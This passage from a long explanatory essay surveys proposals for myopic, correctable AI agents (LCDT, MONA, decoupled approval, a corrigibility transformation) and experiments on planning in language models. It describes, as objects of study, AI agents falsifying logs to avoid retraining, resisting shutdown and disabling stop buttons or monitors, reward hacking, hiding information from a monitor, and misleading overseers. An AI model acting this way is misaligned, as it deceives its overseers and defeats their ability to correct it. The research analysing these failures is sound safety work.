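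Some evidence supports the claim about the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that early attempts to train small neural networks on social dilemmas, without accounting for the other agents' learning, produced greedy strategies. But LOLA, a method that accounts for how the other player learns, found tit-for-tat in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. *Multiagent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* also reports cooperation in a more complex dilemma. These results make defection less certain under policy gradients in general, but they don't show that a myopic agent would cooperate. A tit-for-tat player cooperates because the other player can retaliate later, and an agent that ignores later rounds doesn't have that reason to cooperate.

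The commenter also assumed that the model seeks reward and is not protecting some other goal. OpenAI's alignment blog describes reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. According to OpenAI, a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect another objective, for example by avoiding modification. The 2026 comment covers only the first kind of model, so it is no reason for reassurance about a model that is already deceptively aligned.

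### Cutting the links to other agents

Shimi and evhub tried to build myopia into an agent's decision theory instead of giving the agent a time horizon, because nobody knows how long the horizon should be. If it is too short, the agent is not useful, and if it is too long, the agent may have time to benefit from deception. Under their alternative, lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), an agent assumes that its present decision cannot influence anyone else's decisions or its own later ones.

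Suppose the cleaning robot has to log a spill that it caused. Engineers will read the log tonight and decide whether to retrain it:

log entry → engineers' decision → robot's later decisions → floors cleaned next year

The robot plans a year ahead and expects to clean 300 floors if it keeps its goal. There is an 80% chance that the engineers will retrain it if the log is honest and a 10% chance if the log is false. Falsifying the log takes time, so the robot would clean one fewer floor today.

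A robot that follows ordinary causal decision theory uses every arrow in the causal diagram. A robot that follows LCDT first cuts the last arrow on every path from its present decision to any other decision, which removes the arrows into the engineers' decision and its own later decisions. In place of the cut arrows, it uses a fixed prior about what it will do. If the prior gives a 50% chance of a false log, the robot calculates a 45% chance that the engineers will retrain it, whatever it now writes.

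| Log entry | Floors expected, ordinary causal decision theory | Floors expected, LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 | 165 |
| False | 269 | 164 |

The LCDT robot writes an honest log. A different prior would change both figures in the last column by the same amount, so the honest log would still be ahead by one floor.

The "TI-ignoring" agent described earlier plans as if changes to its reward function could not affect its later actions. LCDT extends this assumption to every agent's actions. An LCDT agent has no reason to persuade its operators not to correct it, because it treats their decision as already fixed. Koen Holtman, who designed the agent in the simulated car factory, commented that LCDT is definitely related to the indifference in the 2015 paper on corrigibility.

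Shimi and evhub tested the theory on a model that cannot distinguish a test from real deployment. In the simplest version, there is one test and one deployment. If the model misbehaves in the test, it gets 1 and an overseer stops it. If it behaves, it is deployed, where misbehaving gives 4 and behaving gives 0. Because it can't distinguish the two situations, it can only choose a single probability q of misbehaving in both, which has an expected value of q + 4q(1 − q). This is highest at q = 5/8. (The post gives ⅓, which is the figure for the usual version of this puzzle, with different rewards.) A model that maximises this value therefore passes the test 3 times in 8 and may then misbehave in deployment. An LCDT model treats its choice as having no effect in the test, because the overseer's decision comes in between, but still counts the 4 it would get for misbehaving in deployment. It therefore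 always misbehaves, and the developers catch it in the test.

LCDT's designers intend this. In the comments, evhub explained that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that is never deceptive, not one that is aligned. If such an agent misbehaves in deployment, it will also have misbehaved in training, where developers can change it until it does the right thing.

### Objections to LCDT

The cuts also remove influence that people would want the agent to have. An LCDT agent has no reason to ask someone to open a door, because it does not believe asking will make any difference. Holtman noted that the agent becomes indifferent to all its options if a person supplies its rewards. It might do well with rewards from a sensor, and would then have less incentive to manipulate bystanders.

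Joe Collman, another commenter, observed that an agent can get around someone's decision without influencing it. If it expects you to press button A, it can rewire the buttons so that A does what B used to do. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide this, since it would not expect hiding it to affect anyone's decision. Collman agreed that the agent would not try to conceal the wiring, but thought it would not try to reveal it either.

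This gap is serious for corrigibility because LCDT removes the incentive to manipulate the operator but leaves the incentive to disable the stop button. Suppose the agent has started an automatic machine that will produce goods worth 10 unless an operator presses the button. Cutting the button's cable lowers the total by 1. The agent treats the probability of a press as fixed, so it cuts the cable whenever that probability is above 10%. The agent in the first example of the task and the button faces the same choice.

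Whether an LCDT agent would resist shutdown depends on how the causal graph represents shutdown. If shutdown changes the agent's later decisions, LCDT cuts the arrow from shutdown to those decisions, and the agent sees nothing to gain by preventing shutdown. If shutdown instead stops those decisions from having any effect, LCDT leaves the arrow from shutdown to their effects, and the agent may try to prevent shutdown.

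Collman's main example has the same difficulty. An LCDT agent is considering whether to burn a man's kite. Burning it would change what the man can do, but the agent must assume it cannot affect his decisions. It may end up 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the man is still flying it. evhub accepted this because the contradiction arises only when the agent makes a decision and does not affect how it learns about the world. Shimi thought there was no contradiction, because the agent decides using a graph that omits the relevant facts. Holtman pictured a man miming with an invisible kite, and worried that an agent planning with such a strange model might choose strange or dangerous actions.

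Collman suggested, for example, that the agent might delete itself to free up disk space, assuming its future self would carry on as before. More generally, it would accept any amount of damage to its goal in return for a tiny gain elsewhere, as long as the damage came only through other agents. evhub again answered that developers would see this in training and correct it. Collman agreed that the agent would not be deceptive, but doubted that anyone could find a version that consistently did the right thing.

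LCDT also permits long-term plans. Suppose an agent can give up 1 today to start building a paperclip factory, which will be worth 10 if its later self finishes it. The agent assumes that today's decision cannot influence its later self, but it can still predict what that self will do. It starts building if its prior puts the chance that its later self will finish the factory above 10%. Designers could fix the prior so that the agent expects to do nothing from now on, but one commenter pointed out that it would then have no reason to gather information or think a problem through. Shimi agreed with this description and said he did not know where the prior should come from. Another commenter thought it misleading to call such an agent myopic, and Shimi suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" instead.

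This all assumes that the agent's world model correctly labels agents. If it represents a person as a collection of cells, none of which is an agent, LCDT cuts no arrows and the agent can manipulate her freely. One commenter described an agent that believes it can't influence any agent, but has found useful inputs to a biological neural network. Shimi and evhub hope that a capable model will learn the concept of an agent anyway, or that it could copy people's habit of seeing agency almost everywhere, but they consider the problem unsolved.

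People also disagreed about whether the cuts would last. A commenter argued that an agent able to build a causal model would notice the missing arrows. evhub replied that the agent can know the arrows exist and simply not act on them, and that it will never see a point in rewriting itself because its later self is one of the agents it cannot influence. A later reader suggested treating the cuts as a preference. The agent would then want to reach its goal without going through other agents, and no discovery about the world would correct that preference.

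If evhub is right, LCDT has the last property of a dumb decision theory when it comes to rewriting itself. The property is less certain to hold for creating new agents. An LCDT agent won't create one in order to use it, but Collman noted that it might create one as a side effect, and that an agent can't be indifferent to its influence on something and also reliably avoid creating it. Like the agent with the correction term, an LCDT agent would have no reason to make its successors stoppable.

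The intended use of LCDT avoids some of these problems. Shimi and evhub want the agent to simulate a person who can consult copies of himself (an idealised form of amplification) and to output whatever he would say. The agent then doesn't need to influence anybody. Collman replied that an accurate simulation of people would probably contain parts that count as agents, and that LCDT would make the agent reason badly about how to adjust them. evhub called this "a real concern" and hoped the agent could do the simulation without creating agents inside it. Collman later said he thought LCDT removed the incentives it targeted, but expected it to be too broken to do anything useful.

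## Making myopic agents useful

An agent that cares only about the present step will not sow a field in spring, because sowing takes effort now and the harvest comes in autumn. Most valuable work also takes effort long before it brings any benefit. Engineers write tests before the program those tests will check, and researchers may read for months before they run an experiment. The difficulty is therefore making a myopic agent competent. In a 2021 online discussion, evhub remarked that people already know how to build weak myopic optimisers, whereas nobody knows how to build an optimiser that obeys people at any level of ability.

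Designers have tried three ways to supply the foresight that a myopic agent lacks. The agent can imitate somebody who plans ahead, seek the approval of an overseer who does, or maximise its own forecast of what each action will eventually achieve. All three let long-term considerations back into the agent's choices, so any of them might also bring back a reason to resist correction.

### Imitating someone who plans ahead

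A myopic imitator tries only to answer the current question as a particular person would. If that person would advise sowing in spring, the agent does too, even though it places no value on the harvest.

A model that imitates one person plans no better than she does. Amplification is meant to raise this limit by letting her consult copies of the model. In the idealised version, she consults copies of herself. Suppose she splits a question about where to build a factory into three smaller questions and gives each to a copy, and the copies do the same. After four rounds of splitting, she and 120 copies have worked on the question. The model learns to predict the answer she would give at the end, without running the 120 copies.

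Imitating a person preserves a myopic model's indifference to correction, because a correction tomorrow does not affect how well today's answer matches the person's. But if that person would resist being replaced, the model might too.

### Where the danger goes

In the 2021 discussion, evhub claimed that a simple and natural kind of myopia would let an agent do all the powerful things people want from advanced AI without ever giving it a reason to deceive them. Yudkowsky endorsed another participant's reading of his objection as something like a conservation law. On this reading, if an AI's plans reliably bring about particular distant results, something must have reasoned about those results, and by default that reasoning is dangerous, whether the agent does it for itself or while working out what somebody else would say.

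Another participant explained why the law might hold. If one of two roads to a shop may be closed, a plan that always gets you there must depend on which road is open. A large project could face many such obstacles, and anything that reliably completes it must have a response to each, including an attempt by the designers to shut the AI down.

The critics concluded that a model trained to imitate a person will either stay short-sighted and miss the part of her reasoning that makes her advice valuable, or capture that part along with the tendency to work around obstacles, including people. A participant arguing Yudkowsky's side doubted that anything as simple as myopia could separate the valuable reasoning from this tendency, since which workarounds people welcome depends on the details of human values.

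evhub accepted much of this. He agreed that a competitive myopic agent would have to understand long-term reasoning fully, and that by default such an agent might well acquire long-term goals of its own. He also agreed that a model that imitates a deceptive person will deceive. His answer was to imitate something that isn't deceptive, such as an honest person with many copies to consult. Developers can't just run that arrangement directly because it would be far too inefficient. On this account, safety comes from the choice of whom to imitate, and myopia is there to keep the trained model from adding motives of its own.

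One participant tested this with a thought experiment about a trustworthy man called Bob. Engineers copy Bob into software and run him so fast that he gets a million years to think while one year passes outside. The participant thought the main problem was finding a Bob who deserved that much trust. Yudkowsky objected to the copying. He expected imitation Bobs to be imperfect, and to kill everyone if people scaled them up to do vast amounts of work. He thought even a faithful copy would break down if people did complicated enough things with it, but that amplification would fail long before then.

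Small errors add up quickly. If each of 121 consultations goes right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is about 30%. At 99.9%, it is about 89%. Amplification can tolerate some mistakes if the people in it check each other's work, but this helps less if every copy makes the same mistake.

evhub thought this was a fair reply to plain imitation, because a model that merely behaves like Bob probably has some other goal that happens to produce similar answers. He wanted a model whose actual goal was to imitate the amplified Bob. He argued that such a model could be fairly simple if its goal concerned only its own outputs and it used something like LCDT, which ignores the agent's influence on other agents. A critic thought the idea barely made sense. To work out what Bob would say, the model has to organise its own thinking and reason about distant consequences,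 so it is already trying to do something other than imitate Bob.

evhub said that the hardest part was training, since developers would have to obtain this model and not one with a hidden goal. He also conceded that an imitation of an amplified person would probably not be capable enough, and suggested more powerful targets. For example, the model could output the hypothesis that scores best when the amplified person's prior beliefs are multiplied by how well the hypothesis fits the data. So his defence shows at most that the right imitator would have no motive of its own to deceive. It does not show that anyone can train that imitator, or that it would be useful enough to be worth training.

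A more modest argument for imitation is that a model that copies alignment researchers should be about as safe as they are. This holds if the model copies them correctly and does the same kind of work they would have done. Amplification makes the second condition less likely to hold, because people who answer fragments of a question for one another are not doing ordinary research.

### Approval for each action

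Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, get the foresight from an overseer's judgement. Their training method, MONA, is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and repeats four steps:

1. The agent observes its situation and acts.
2. The environment gives it an immediate reward, rᴵ, which is often zero.
3. The overseer forecasts how much the action will help with the rest of the task, and expresses this as an approval score, rᴬ, without seeing what happens next.
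4. Training makes the action more or less likely according to rᴵ + rᴬ.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that come later. MONA leaves those rewards out, so the agent learns a long-term plan only if each action in it looks useful to the overseer. MONA is a practical version of Christiano's proposal for approval-seeking agents.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, such as covering a camera and then breaking a rule. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which fails if they don't notice it. Under MONA, it is enough that the overseer sees no good reason to cover the camera, even if she doesn't realise that doing so is the start of a trick.

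Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram like the one for reward tampering to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to control its present reward, including the overseer's approval.

### MONA in experiments

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but had no instruction to check that they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed.

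With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, so a program could pass by always returning that answer. The model's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better, held-out tests. MONA produced a lower measured reward and better programs. The researchers trained ten models with each method. They had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they think this may have affected what it learned.

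Suppose, for illustration, that thorough tests score 0.9 and the program then scores 0.6 for passing 60% of them, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the program scores 1 for passing them all. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two scores, so it rewards trivial tests (1.8) more than thorough ones (1.5). MONA uses only the tests' own score when it trains the first step, so it rewards thorough tests more.

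If both kinds of test scored 0.9, MONA would not favour either. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, raised this with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner thought that the scoring model probably gave some credit for thoroughness even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, and said that the team had not tested a scorer that ignored thoroughness. He considered the scorer a fair model of a human overseer, who would also find ten near-identical tests odd. Both methods used the same scorer, so the scoring alone cannot explain the difference between them. But MONA needs the overseer to prefer the honest first step at least slightly, because otherwise the result depends on what the model happens to try first.

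The second experiment used invented loan applications. A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

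Neither model set off the monitor, but the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described one applicant's debt-to-income ratio as "very low" when she was Welsh, but warned about her thin margin when only her nationality was changed to English. It scored higher than any model could without using nationality, and its score fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA model scored about as well as it could have without that information, and the swap made no difference.

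The monitor seems to have mattered less than this suggests. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still hid the information in its tone. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

In the third experiment, an agent moved boxes around a small grid. It received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, minus 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when a camera saw a box go in. The researchers wanted it to push in one box. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view and pushed both of the grid's boxes into the hole, whereas a MONA agent with perfect approval pushed in only one. When the researchers added noise to the approval scores, the MONA agent needed to look further ahead to succeed at all. Even with a lot of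 noise, it still performed well at some intermediate horizon without blocking the camera.

### Approval that depends on results

The loan experiment shows why it is risky for an overseer to check her forecasts by seeing what an action leads to. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the summaries again carried hidden signals of nationality. The model being trained had learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries.

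They therefore rank ways of giving approval by how much the approval depends on results. In the safest method, the overseer asks whether the action would help if she had to finish the task herself, but this rules out any plan she couldn't carry out. They expect she will often do better to judge how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, without seeing what it does next. She could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high reward, and raise the action's price without telling her why. At the other extreme, she lets the agent finish and scores the outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

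*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested an overseer that had to learn what to approve. Heath used the grid with the camera and trained one classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict the trick. The approval score was the difference between their predictions. The best agent never used the trick, but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. In data released with the original experiment, an agent with perfect approval did the task 99.9% of the time, while an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used the trick 91.5% of the time.

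This doesn't show that learned approval is safe. Heath's best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Most of his results also come from single runs.

Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that MONA rules out good plans that people can't understand, along with bad ones. For example, in a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Because of this drawback, MONA's developers don't recommend it for today's systems. They see it as preparation for systems whose mistakes people can no longer reliably detect.

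MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. Lindner told Filan that the team discouraged this by penalising long programs, and argued that people can catch such tricks more easily when the agent has only one step to carry them out. Developers would therefore need to choose steps that they can evaluate and that are too small to allow unacceptable harm.

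### Misleading the overseer

Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) questions whether approval removes the incentive for long-term scheming. In the example Filan recalls from it, an AI is writing a book that will be propaganda in favour of AI, and an overseer scores each paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. She may not realise that it will be propaganda, may be taken in by it, or may expect it to sell well. In each case, she approves the first paragraph, and the AI learns to carry out a long-term plan that she would reject if she understood it. Future reward has no direct effect on training, but her mistaken expectations affect it through the scores she gives.

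Lindner answers this kind of worry by arguing that the plan must look at least as good to the overseer as an honest one at every step, and that the plans an AI finds by default will usually look strange. This is a reason to expect fewer such plans, but a weaker one if the AI can judge what will impress her. Letting the AI explain its actions could improve her forecasts, but Farquhar and colleagues note that it can also make single-step reward hacking more likely.

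They also cite Ngo for the problem that myopic training may not produce myopic cognition. MONA removes a training incentive to pursue long-term schemes, but the model may already have a character that leads it to pursue them.

The most direct way to get approval is to interfere with the overseer. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that alters her brain chemistry so that she approves of whatever it has just done. A one-step horizon does not prevent this if the change takes effect before she scores the action.

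### Separating the score from the act

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) relies on the fact that the overseer would usually disapprove of interference if asked about it first. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, and training reinforces only the one it asked about.

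Suppose the agent can either help its user, which she would score at 5, or tamper with the scores, which she would score at −5. Tampering adds 20 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. In ordinary approval training, the user scores each action after the agent takes it, so tampering gets −5 + 20 = 15, helping gets 5, and the agent learns to tamper.

Now suppose it asks about an independently chosen action, and tampers a fraction t of the time. Its average score is 5 + 20t when it asks about helping and −5 + 20t when it asks about tampering. Helping scores 10 points higher whatever t is, so training steadily favours it.

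Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is then the same as it would be without tampering. They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents could interfere with their feedback. Standard agents tampered, but agents with decoupled approval performed well on the task without tampering. The Q-learning version needs an adjustment for how often the agent asks about each action, or the agent can learn to tamper.

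The proof assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount, as the 20 does here, but persuasion rarely does this. If reading propaganda raised the overseer's score for tampering by 20 and left her score for helping unchanged, then asking about tampering would bring an average score of −5 + 20t, against 5 for helping. Once the agent tampered more than half the time, training would make it tamper more. Ngo's book has this problem because it is meant to change what the reader thinks of AI in particular.

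Separating the score from the act also has a limit that no algorithm removes, because the overseer can't judge an action without being told about it, and what she learns may influence her. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes this trade-off using Ngo's example. Reading the propaganda book may persuade her, but if she doesn't read it, she is worse at predicting its effects. If she then refuses whatever she can't predict, the agent can take only actions with obvious and immediate benefits, which again makes it too short-sighted to be very useful.

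Approval therefore makes the agent less indifferent and more dependent on its overseer's judgement. This can help, because an agent that would otherwise leave a loose cable alone will plug it in if the overseer approves of repairs. But the overseer must care about more than the task, because one who scored actions only by how much work would eventually get done might approve of disabling an off switch.

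### Forecasting as if corrections could be refused

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Rubi Hudson deals with that problem by changing what the forecast assumes. The agent makes the forecast itself, so its foresight is not limited to what an overseer can understand.

The method starts with an ordinary goal and the far-sighted values that an agent with that goal would assign to its actions. It then lets the agent refuse any correction without penalty, and makes the agent myopic. The agent's immediate reward for each action is the far-sighted value that action would have under the original goal if the agent refused corrections. The agent gets this reward even if it accepts corrections, and a small bonus if it does accept them.

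Hudson illustrates this with an agent walking to a target. On the direct route, it crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It can also take a detour to a button that disables those requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 and the detour 9, the tile triggers a request half the time, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
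|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuses requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accepts requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour to the button, refuses requests | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to the button, accepts requests | 9 | 9.1 |

With its original goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. If its designers force it to accept requests, it compares 5 with 9 and takes the detour. Myopia alone would not change this, because even an agent with no interest in the future would take the detour if it received those forecasts as immediate rewards. After the transformation, the best choice is to take the direct route and accept any request. If requests came 90% of the time, the 5 in the table would fall to 1, but none of the rewards would change.

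### What the transformation guarantees

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible for every original goal that does not value keeping or changing the agent's goal. This holds because the rewards are already calculated as if the agent refuses corrections, so making corrections ineffective would not change the rewards or the agent's actions.

Until the first correction request arrives, the agent also performs as well on the original goal as an agent that still has it. This part of the theorem assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions, not its goal. The assumption can fail if people treat a correctable agent differently. Hudson expects them to cooperate with it more, but they might also send it more corrections.

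A plain myopic agent has a reason to resist a shutdown that would cut off its present reward. Hudson's agent lacks this reason because it receives its reward when it selects an action, before carrying it out. Operators can therefore stop the action halfway without reducing the reward. The agent also gains nothing by rewriting its goal or the way it evaluates actions, since it has already received its reward by the time any change takes effect.

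This approach depends on the forecasts, and Hudson suggests training part of the network, called a critic, to make them. When no correction arrives, accepting and refusing correction lead to the same results, so the critic can learn about refusal even from an agent that usually accepts. But a critic trained for accuracy may favour actions with predictable results. Hudson proposes having two critics compete so that neither gains from influencing the choice.

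Like an agent with utility indifference, the transformed agent plans as if nobody would ever correct it, and has no reason to repair a broken shutdown button. MONA limits an agent to plans that an overseer finds sensible, but this agent will follow a harmful plan that nobody understands, and will continue until somebody stops it.

### Successors

An agent may prefer helpers that ignore commands because operators can't interrupt their work. Suppose such a helper is worth 10 to the agent, while one that obeys commands is worth only 6 because the operators might stop it. Hudson extends the transformation by also letting the agent refuse corrections on its helpers' behalf. In the forecast, the obedient helper then keeps working too, so its value rises to about 10.

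Hudson then subtracts a penalty for creating any helper that isn't corrigible, or that might create others that aren't. The penalty must exceed the largest possible difference in value between any two actions. If that difference is 10, a penalty of 11 reduces the disobedient helper's value to −1, so the agent builds the obedient one. According to the theorem, the agent and its successors are then corrigible, with no loss of performance on the penalised goal before a correction request.

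To apply the penalty, the designers must know which actions create such helpers. Hudson assumes a known list, and suggests that for now it could be actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Like a penalty for disabling the shutdown button, the penalty covers only what the designers thought to list, so it would miss, for example, the stamp collector's hired buyer.

### Two gridworld tests

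Hudson first tested the method in a grid with two tiles that each shut the agent down 90% of the time. One tile represented the operators' official shutdown channel, and the other represented an unauthorised one. The agent could disable either tile by pressing a button, and could refuse shutdown from the official tile. It was supposed to disable the unauthorised tile and accept shutdown from the official one. Each row below gives results from 64 trained agents with both tiles active.

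| Agent | Disabled the official tile | Refused shutdown | Accepted shutdown | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.3% | 87.5% |
| Large bonus for shutdown | 10.9% | 75.0% | 9.4% | 85.9% |
| Unable to refuse | 62.5% | 0% | 0% | 48.4% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 3.1% | 0% | 89.1% | 10.9% |

The transformed agents accepted shutdown about as often as the official tile signaled it. When neither tile was active, they all reached the target. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly disabled the tile, as expected from the worked example.

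The comparison with the large-bonus agents is less informative. They could earn 128 for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching the target, so well-trained agents should have accepted far more often. Their low acceptance rate suggests that they had not learned to choose the higher reward.

In the second test, an agent received a reward of 1 for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it usually triggered an update. Accepting the update replaced the agent's policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. The agent was supposed to pick fruit without regard to supervision and accept any update.

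Where fruit covered 60% of the tiles, standard agents refused updates in about 95% of trials. Agents that couldn't refuse avoided the supervised fruit, picking an average of 0.33 pieces compared with 7.8 for standard agents. Transformed agents accepted an update in 98% of trials. Agents trained with a large bonus for updates did so in 96% of trials, but where fruit was scarcer the figure was only 74%, compared with 95% for transformed agents. Agents trained with the bonus also often walked past ripe fruit to look for the supervised kind.

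Both tests used small networks and a clearly marked channel for corrections. Hudson also described a transformed goal to three language models in a prompt, and the rate at which they disabled a monitor fell from 73% to 1%. But the prompt included an explicit instruction not to disable the monitor, which the models may simply have been following.

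## What experiments with trained systems show

Experiments can test whether short-sighted training produces short-sighted behaviour, and whether trained models have a stake in whether they are corrected. Most of the models in these experiments were not designed to be myopic, but they show which behaviours a short horizon would have to remove.

### A short-sighted learner that cooperates with itself

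Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether an agent that learns only from its present reward really ignores the next one. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting raises the agent's present reward by 0.5, whatever it did last time. But it lowers the next reward by 1, so an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step and one that always cooperates gets 0. With a discount factor of 0, the agent should defect every time, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

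Agents trained by an ordinary policy-gradient method with a discount factor of 0 almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still learned only from its present reward.

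One cause is that selection can cover a longer period than learning. If several steps pass between replacements, a cooperative learner has time to benefit from its earlier cooperation, and selection then copies it. But agents also cooperated when replacements happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a step ago, so its present reward tends to be higher and selection favours it.

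The experiments tested each explanation separately. When an outer learner that maximised total reward over a set number of steps replaced the population, agents cooperated only if that number was greater than one. Q-learning agents with a discount factor of 0 and no outer selection cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Most of such an agent's defections follow other defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperation follows earlier cooperation and earns 0, so it can estimate that cooperating is about as good as defecting. It then behaves like the superrational agent that refrained from pressing the button, but without reasoning about copies of itself.

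Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation almost to the level of the ordinary method, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed both what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the predictions in that simulation accurate sooner but also changed the users faster.

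The prisoner's dilemma experiments show that a discount factor of 0 in the learning rule does not guarantee myopic behavior if something outside that rule selects agents by their results. Developers select this way when they train several models and keep the best performer. The agents had only one adjustable number each, however, so they are weak evidence about what a language model would learn. In the MONA experiments, language models that learned from immediate reward and approval avoided the two-step tricks, so myopic training can work on short tasks.

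### Planning towards a rhyme

Language models first learn by predicting the next word of a text. This training is less short-sighted than it sounds, because an error on a later word also adjusts the computations that the network makes at earlier words.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planning inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to concepts. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

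These features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, which changed when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". When the researchers injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some plans.

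Smaller models plan less. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words before it. They asked Qwen-3 models to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the smallest models always chose "a". Disabling the internal features that represent the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many failures. When the models completed couplets, the larger ones often identified a rhyme early but seldom built the line towards it.

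In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), rhyme information at the line break likewise increased with size across Gemma-3 models from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. But models of similar size can differ, as in *What's the plan?* (2026), where an intervention at the line break changed the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the task also matters, as models looked only a few words ahead when producing text from a simple grammar but further ahead when finding a path.

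Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In one task, the model had to say whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a list. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the model's final answer from its internal state. The probe's accuracy was little better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier questions, the probe could roughly predict the answer much earlier. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models have a "myopic horizon" and mostly work out one step at a time.

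This is a limit on foresight inside the network, so it doesn't make the model a myopic agent. A model can write a plan at the top of a long document and follow it for hours, even if its internal state never represents anything more than a step ahead. Planning a rhyme also doesn't make a model far-sighted in the sense that matters for correction, because the rhyme belongs to the same response as the words before it. A model could plan every line this way without giving up anything for the sake of a later conversation.

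### Money now or money later

Researchers have also tried to measure how much language models value the future by asking them to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later, as economists do with people.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how much delayed money each model valued as highly as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, so distant rewards keep more of their value than under a constant discount factor. Larger models' choices fitted this curve better.

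*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people discount delayed money. The usual hyperbolic formula divides a delayed sum by 1 + k × the delay in days, so a higher k means less patience. People had a k of about 0.013, which makes $100 in 30 days worth about $72 now. The models had a k below 0.005, which makes the same $100 worth at least $87 now.

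But these preferences are not very stable. A model with 4 billion parameters became less patient when it wrote out its reasoning, while one with 8 billion became more patient. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not vary with the delay and the extra money offered for waiting as consistent discounting would require. *Utility Engineering* excluded models with inconsistent choices from its main analysis, so its results probably make language models look more consistent than they are.

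Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a deadline. They offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and asked which was better if only results within a period of one to five years counted. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, chose the larger one about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time. So stating a horizon in a prompt does not reliably make a small model choose according to it, even in a simple financial choice.

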